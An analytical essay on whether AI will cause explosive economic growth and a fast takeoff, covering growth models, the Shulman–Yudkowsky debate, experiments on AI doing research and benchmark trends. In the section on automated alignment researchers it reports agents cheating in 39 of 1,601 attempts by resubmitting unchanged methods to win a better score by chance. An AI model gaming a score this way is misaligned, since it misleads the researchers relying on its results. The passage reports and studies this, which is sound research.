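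*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* shows how much a model's starting assumptions matter. In its simulation, AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this result with the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. The two models have much in common, including research that benefits from automation. But Davidson and his co-authors start by assuming that AI has automated all software research, which many safety researchers regard as the hardest step to predict.

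Many models also assume that any number of researchers can work in parallel, so that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion however large it already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers can help one another only if they can divide a problem into separate pieces and combine the results. A million AI researchers might all have to wait for the same experiment. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably cause a technological explosion, but such limits could delay it.

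The economist Daron Acemoglu's much lower estimate concerns a different period and a different kind of AI. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the next decade. His method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5 per cent of all work by a fifth, productivity would rise by 1 per cent over ten years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year.

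Such an estimate assumes that AI affects only a small part of the economy within the decade and doesn't greatly speed up research. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. That would still raise productivity by only about 7 per cent over the decade. Both figures help in judging how useful limited AI will be, but they have almost no bearing on an economy in which AI can do nearly every job.

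### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why growth might not become explosive even if AI could do most or all human work. For each, they judged how likely it was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Their main reply | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold almost worldwide for decades, despite huge incentives to drop them | Unlikely |
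| Land, energy or capital runs short | Land and energy use could still grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is too gradual | Even a slow transition would probably take 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, with machines poorly able to make up for them | Unlikely |
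| Statistics miss the growth | Official output figures have shown little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Customers prefer human services | If a quarter of tasks stayed human for this reason, output could still rise eightfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | None could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
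| Physics limits production | The limits are still very far away | Very unlikely |

If each of the five "unlikely" objections had a 15 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 56 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For instance, if great intelligence is good at overcoming obstacles, it will probably overcome several of them. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and that any estimate below 20 per cent is unreasonably low.

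Their replies about customers, physical limits and earlier technologies are convincing, because each objection is either compatible with an enormous increase in output or doesn't account for what is unusual about AI. They are less certain about how strictly governments would regulate, how fast land, energy and capital could expand, how quickly automation would proceed, and how much economic value superhuman ability would have.

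Their evidence on capital is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They point out that China has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and about 15 per cent in its best years, so explosive growth would need to be only twice as fast as that peak. But China was installing technology that richer countries had already developed. An AI boom would require building new kinds of factories, power stations and robots worldwide, at twice the speed.

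Their historical example of failed regulation also has limits. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and industrial machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the bans. England let its own factories use the machines, however. The example shows that a valuable technology is hard to contain within one country, but it provides little evidence about whether a country can prevent its own hospitals or courts from using it.

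### Would regulation block the gains?

Yudkowsky thought that regulation would prevent AI from having much effect on output before the end. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Shulman went through US output industry by industry, looking for large areas that the law left open:

- **Manufacturing**, worth trillions of dollars. Robotic factories were already legal, and companies could build new ones in friendly jurisdictions. The obstacle was that robots could not yet do enough of the tasks cheaply.
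- **Warehouses**, part of a logistics industry worth hundreds of billions. Amazon already used many robots, and their software limited what they could do.
- **Driving**, also worth hundreds of billions. Regulators had let Tesla sell its driver-assistance system, and many were keen on self-driving cars that had no more accidents than people do.
- **Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels**, worth about a trillion. AI could take orders and track stock with few legal obstacles.
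- **Software**, worth nearly half a trillion and almost wholly unregulated in how companies write it.
- **Finance**, worth over a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management. Sales and marketing in general were also large and fairly free of regulation.
- **Medicine and law**, where a licensed professional could simply relay a machine's advice and serve many more people.

Shulman thought that large numbers of very persuasive chatbots, which could also coach people through manual jobs, would be enough to more than double US output, even with strong cost disease. Under Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, AI would have to do about 38 per cent of all work for free to double output if the people and equipment it displaced could move freely to the remaining work. If they stayed idle, the share would rise to about 80 per cent. Shulman's claim is therefore plausible if displaced workers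 find other useful things to do, but very ambitious otherwise.

Yudkowsky answered by applying the same style of reasoning to early 2020. An optimist could have predicted that some country would let companies build factories for Covid vaccines well before US regulators approved the vaccines. Israel or another buyer would then pay a high price for early doses, the results would show that the vaccines worked, and other governments would follow. Yudkowsky thought this was one of many wrong predictions that such reasoning would have led to. In his view, Shulman's survey gave many reasons for optimism without saying how much to allow for things going badly wrong.

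Shulman replied that medicines are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, so they are a poor guide to the rest. He said regulation had improved dramatically during the pandemic, though not nearly as much as it should have. He had correctly bet that high demand would lead countries to approve and distribute the vaccines faster than ever before, but he lost another bet on how well the United States would control the pandemic. His main answer was that past growth figures already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", since growth continued even though electricity and computers also met with foolish laws and bad management.

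This is a good answer to the claim that blunders will cancel out the gains, but it is less persuasive about timing. Companies and governments had decades to correct their mistakes with electricity. If a takeoff lasts a year or two, even an ordinary delay in changing the rules could outlast it.

Yudkowsky also argued that, even without legal obstacles, Amazon couldn't ship ten times as many goods if its warehouse costs fell by a factor of ten. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had plenty of market share to gain. That explains why one company would benefit, but sales taken from competitors don't add to total output. Lower warehouse costs would raise total output only when the freed workers and money produced something else, so this part of the dispute is about weak links.

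### Which premises divide the camps

The long-run forecasts depend most on whether AI can eventually do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output becomes infinite if machines can take over every task, but growth falls to about half a per cent a year if 3 per cent of tasks always need people. If automation proceeds at the pace seen in private business, we couldn't use ordinary growth figures to distinguish these two scenarios for the next 75 years.

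The speed of adoption matters more for the argument between Christiano, Shulman and Yudkowsky. If AI takes over another 1 per cent of all tasks each year at no cost, people move to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then output is proportional to 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of tasks left to people. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year during the first decade of automation, and by about 15 per cent a year while *f* falls from 20 to 10 per cent. It quadruples in the year when *f* falls from 2 to 1 per cent.

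Growth can therefore look ordinary for decades and then explode, even if automation is steady. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output would more than quadruple in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, at which point about 3.4 per cent of tasks would be left to people. A fast takeoff would require a sudden jump in the share of work that AI does. That could happen if companies held back from using AI until it could do a whole job, or if an intelligence explosion automated most of the remaining tasks within months, as Shulman's forecast implies.

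Physical inputs and regulation determine how much AI would affect the economy before such an explosion. If robots, power stations and chips take years to build, or governments are slow to permit their use, AI could become superhuman at research while most people's work stayed much the same. Economic output could then stay near its trend until late in AI's development, as Yudkowsky predicts.

Weak links could also make AI dangerous before it makes people much richer. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until most of an economy's weak links disappear, but an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking just one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming might barely raise output but could still help someone bring down the financial system.

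## Experiments on AI doing research work

Every model of an intelligence explosion requires an assumption about how much AI speeds up research. Experiments can measure the speedup for particular kinds of work, and they are more reliable than asking people, who can be badly wrong about how much AI has helped them.

### METR's developer trials

The best demonstration of such misjudgement is a trial that METR ran in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports on 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they had defined every task beforehand, they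 couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Economics experts had forecast a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts had forecast 38 per cent.

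The slowdown doesn't apply to programming in general, because the participants knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used the AI code editor Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same work. The finding that participants misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better, and it is a reason for caution about surveys in which AI company staff estimate their own productivity gains.

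METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

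Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance could explain the apparent savings. A more serious problem for METR was that some developers chose not to take part, or held back certain tasks. A growing share refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

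Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three. The total saving is 31 per cent, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will measure only 10 per cent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

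METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than the raw figures, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest "material acceleration". That is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' expectations about which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial showed how unreliable such expectations can be. METR is considering other designs, including one in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

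### When a computer can score the result

Other experiments have AI do the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new version of its language model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast.

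For comparison, Anthropic says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, but it doesn't say how much faster a person could make it with more time. It also warns that the figures depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was and don't represent a real-world gain in training speed. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because all the models started with the same code.

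Anthropic also had AI agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

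Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger test of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers and had them correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train on the output of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability.

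The comparison group was 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea improved the score without failing the check on general ability, so the human results were easy to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they suggest people could refine the methods agents find.

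Two other results are more convincing. For each of the ten behaviours, the agents' leading method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human guidance didn't help, since 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent in about 60 hours. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. A weaker AI had improved a stronger one, but in its behaviour rather than its capabilities. The score also came from the same kind of test that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the model's results on.

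Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch when a fixed test measures success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research are much harder to check. Automated research on them could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice.

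### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study led from Princeton University, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI usage and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

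They gave one paper two points out of six and the other one point, and rejected both. The agents had handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they abandoned those hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Another AI reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

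Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The model used better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and no person tried to answer the same questions in six days. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Some of the study's leaders had previously argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, as they acknowledge. But the results contradicted some of the team's expectations. Of 11 collaborators who made a prediction about the engineering beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

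Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the two teams' results can be compared. The model could beat experienced researchers' untested ideas when it had a score to improve, but it failed when it had to judge for itself what was worth pursuing. This fits Christiano's claim that a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one, and Shulman's expectation that weaknesses will keep AI from fully automating AI research until late. Yudkowsky could reply that the missing judgement is the core of general intelligence. None of these experiments shows how suddenly AI will acquire that judgement.

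The experiments also do not show how much AI progress depends on research judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, AI could speed up the field a great deal without being able to write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster AI development.

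### From one task to a whole research programme

Even a huge gain on one task may barely speed up a research programme. If the programme spends a share *p* of its time on a task, and that task becomes *s* times as fast while everything else stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a programme that spends part of its time waiting for training code to run:

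| Share of time spent waiting | Code runs 3 times as fast | Code runs 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first threefold gain, unless the programme does little else. At Anthropic, Claude already writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

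Time per task can also understate the gain. A developer who supervises three AI agents at once may take as long as before to finish each task, but complete three times as many. METR had trouble measuring this kind of work in its second trial. But faster work is of little use if it goes in the wrong direction, as it did in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Testing the limits of compute

In the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that historical data can't show how much a shortage of compute would slow automated research. Their own estimates of the returns to research relied partly on counting papers about language models, but important ideas came from other fields, such as computer vision. They also calculate that if compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, all their central estimates could fall below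 the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of experiment. The first would randomly give AI researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare how much each group improves AI software. The second would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The third would vary algorithms and data separately to find out how much past progress came from better data.

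The budgets in the first experiment would have to differ enormously. If labour and compute have equal weight, a team with less compute should achieve the following share of what a fully funded team achieves, depending on how easily labour can replace compute:

| Compute budget | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| One tenth | 18% | 32% | 43% |
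| One hundredth | 2% | 10% | 30% |

Differences in skill and luck between researchers would easily hide the gaps in the top row. The experiment would also have to last long enough for people to learn to work with less compute. Ho and Whitfill add that testing methods at the largest scale requires as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it. One reader commented that it would be better to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues have since begun studying these obstacles.

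*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports small-scale tests of whether past gains from better algorithms depend on compute. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from small language models, separately and together, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same error. The features they tested, including the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient in total. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total below 100-fold.

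They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets gave an advantage of about 350-fold. Developers had also learned to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, and this balancing becomes more valuable at larger scales. Together, these two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

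These figures are a huge extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The reconstructed total of 3,360-fold is also less than a sixth of the original estimate, and the team did not test improvements in data. But if the pattern is right, some of what looked like software progress happened because growing compute budgets made existing ideas more valuable. That part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing. AI researchers with only enough compute for small experiments might also fail to notice an advance like the transformer.

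This is evidence against a very fast explosion driven by software alone, but it doesn't rule one out. Large AI companies already have a great deal of compute, so they could benefit immediately from a new method that works best at large scale. The transformer's history is mixed evidence on whether progress comes in jumps. It was a single, very important discovery, as Yudkowsky would expect, but much of its benefit came gradually as budgets grew.

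Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data. If so, the strength of the feedback loop would depend on whether AI can produce better data as readily as better algorithms. About three-quarters of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed used data generated by the model they were correcting, but changing a small model's behaviour requires far less data than training a leading model from scratch.

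## Public measurements of AI capability: smooth trend or break

Public test scores cover well over a hundred models and several years, while experiments on automated research cover one task or project at a time. The scores are therefore a better place to look for the kinks in AI progress that Shulman said would suggest Yudkowsky's view is right.

### How the scaling predictions turned out

A scaling law describes the regular fall in a language model's loss as compute, data and parameters increase. In September 2021, Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed what such laws implied for GPT-4, which did not yet exist. GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train, so Yudkowsky reasoned that on Christiano's view someone should be willing to spend $120 million on its successor. Better algorithms would roughly triple the effect of that money, so GPT-4 would have about 30 times GPT-3's effective training budget.

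Yudkowsky said he would not be terribly surprised if benchmark results stayed on trend and GPT-4 still did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman replied that people's impressions of a model had correlated well with its benchmark results, and he expected that to continue. Because the scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), he was pretty confident they would hold for the next couple, but not for ten more.

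OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Shulman was right. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 scores 126 and its immediate predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores 113. That gap is larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 two years later. People also noticed the difference when they talked to the models. But Yudkowsky had thought the trend was more likely to break between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than before GPT-4. He had also warned that people who bet on a trend continuing tend to win a little many times and then lose a lot when it stops. For both reasons, Shulman deserves only modest credit for one more correct prediction.

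Something closer to what he described happened in November 2026. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra tied for the top score on Epoch AI's index, but most user feedback was negative. The complaint in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* is that the model solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted. Scores and user impressions can therefore differ, though here people doubted the model's judgement more than its intelligence.

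### How the index and the time horizon work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 37 benchmarks in early 2026, gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit this equation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Models can be compared without all taking the same benchmarks, as long as the sets they take overlap. Epoch AI (2025) could therefore compare leading models with others trained with 100,000 times less compute. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

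To measure time horizons, METR times skilled workers on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon is a sixteenth of the 50 per cent one. This is why a model can have a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent success and one hour at 80 per cent, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in METR's first estimate.

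According to Naam, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Both measures have the weakness of relying mostly on tasks with clear answers, and they overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, when the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40 per cent in October of that year. A later Epoch AI analysis separates reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, from earlier kinds. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for the others. Epoch AI had found a similar break in some other measures of capability, but one of the four measures in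 its report showed no acceleration, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

The growth of the time horizon depends heavily on where one starts counting. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth per year | A five-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 34 hours |
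| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

Some of the steepening came from a change of tasks. When METR adopted a larger set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Even with the smaller fall, the ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's became 2.4 times as large, which added more than one doubling to the trend although neither model had changed. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval.

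The time horizon has become less useful as models have improved. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats anything above that as unreliable with the present tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them, and it has so few that a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate substantially. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

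The index had more room left. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra in September. Extrapolating the trend up to June gave 168 for the week of Fable 5.2's release, with a 90 per cent range from about 164 to 174, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range.

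Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it, so the score is unlikely to be a fluke of one company's model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November. The best score rose by about 11 points between June and November, roughly twice the earlier pace, but Epoch AI also changed its scoring method that autumn, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Measured from GPT-5 in August 2025, the pace is about 19 points a year, only a third above the trend. A further acceleration looks more likely than it did in the summer, but a few months of records aren't enough to establish one.

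### The same scores on different scales

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky complained that people could always redraw a graph until progress looked steady. Around 2000, people admired the rising clock speeds of computer chips. When clock speeds stopped rising, they kept Moore's Law going by plotting a different measure, even though home computers improved far more in the 1990s than in the 2010s.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much the choice of scale matters. It measures how efficiently an AI agent learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported these best scores in 2026 on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test:

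| Model | Score | Odds (score ÷ shortfall from 100%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | 0.005 | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | 0.43 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 1.68 | 0.5 |

Scores rose by about 7 percentage points a month between March and July and by about 24 a month between July and September, so progress measured in raw scores more than tripled in speed. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rose by 1.1 a month in the earlier period and 1.0 in the later one, so progress on that scale did not accelerate.

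There is a good reason to use log-odds. A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling, so steady improvement usually produces an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The equation behind Epoch AI's index assumes this shape, because it sets the log-odds of a score equal to *a*(*C* − *D*), which rises in a straight line with ability. But log-odds can also exaggerate small differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. That score has log-odds of 6.9, which would mean that the software around the model had added six months of progress.

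Progress appears to slow when the horizontal axis is Epoch AI's index. For each point gained on the index, the log-odds rose by about 0.7 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 but by only about 0.2 between Opus 5 and Astra. The same three scores can therefore show an acceleration, a steady climb or a slowdown, depending on the scales used. None of these scales is the true one, and three results are too few for a confident trend. A claimed break is convincing only if it appears on a scale chosen beforehand or on several scales at once.

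### Were reasoning models a jump?

The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a break in the public measurements. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. The table below applies the AI Impacts formula for the size of a jump to Epoch AI's index. Its last column shows how far each new record exceeded the earlier pace. That pace was 6 points a year for the two models from 2024 and 14 points a year for the rest.

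| Model | Released | Score | Gain on last record | Ahead of earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 10 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 9 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 1 month behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 6.5 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 5 | 2 months |

Counted as a single event, o1-mini and o1 added roughly a year and a half of progress. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the steeper trend that followed matters more. It fits Grace's observation that jumps in technology tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress.

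Several details suggest that the acceleration did not come from a single secret discovery. Epoch AI estimates that it began five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, although such dates are imprecise. Rivals also caught up quickly. DeepSeek's R1 scored 140 in January 2025, above o1-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February. The older approach had not failed either. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model, also came out in February and scored about two points above its own trend line.

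After o1, the record rose through many smaller steps at several companies. This looks like many teams improving one good idea, with more compute each time. *METR Time Horizons* argues that part of the acceleration came from giving reinforcement learning a growing share of compute, and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is already large. The index had not slowed by November 2026.

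Claude Mythos Preview looked more like a jump when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, considered four possible explanations: the result was a fluke, Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute, the model learned general planning skills that make ever longer tasks possible, or AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found a fluke or extra compute the most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months.

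Todd also named some results to watch. He estimated that Mythos would have an 80 per cent time horizon of about six hours, but according to Naam, METR's figure was three hours. Three hours is still about three times Opus 4.6's figure from two months earlier, a gain that would have taken four to five months at the post-2024 pace. Todd also asked whether the next big releases would be above trend on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available Mythos-class model, was within a point of the trend line. Mythos looks more like a break on Anthropic's own index, and unreleased models make the trend harder to judge, but on public measures Mythos was at most a few months early.

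*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a possible break of another kind. Its tests measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. An earlier forecast had put the horizon for such tasks at 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 tests, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on only four. The gain was large, but its size is uncertain because so many tests were near their ceiling that the usual curve no longer fitted well.

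### Shulman's kink test

Companies rarely publish the loss curves that Shulman's test requires, so researchers have to use scores on hard mathematics and programming problems instead.

In mathematics the best substitute is Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, whose hardest problems are in Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of below 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025), about 75 per cent for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and 88 per cent for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). In log-odds, the scores rose by at least 0.67 a month up to April and by about 0.58 a month afterwards. Opus 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time, so the leading models may have improved more slowly before April than this suggests, but the figures show no clear acceleration.

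The scores for programming are less complete. *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, from the news site LeoDex, reports 80.3 per cent for Fable 5 and 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software engineering problems. That is a big gap for two models released less than seven weeks apart, but it did not last. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra gained seven points over OpenAI's July model on an index of coding ability and drew level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If one company had found a secret method far more powerful than the transformer, its rivals should not have caught up within three months.

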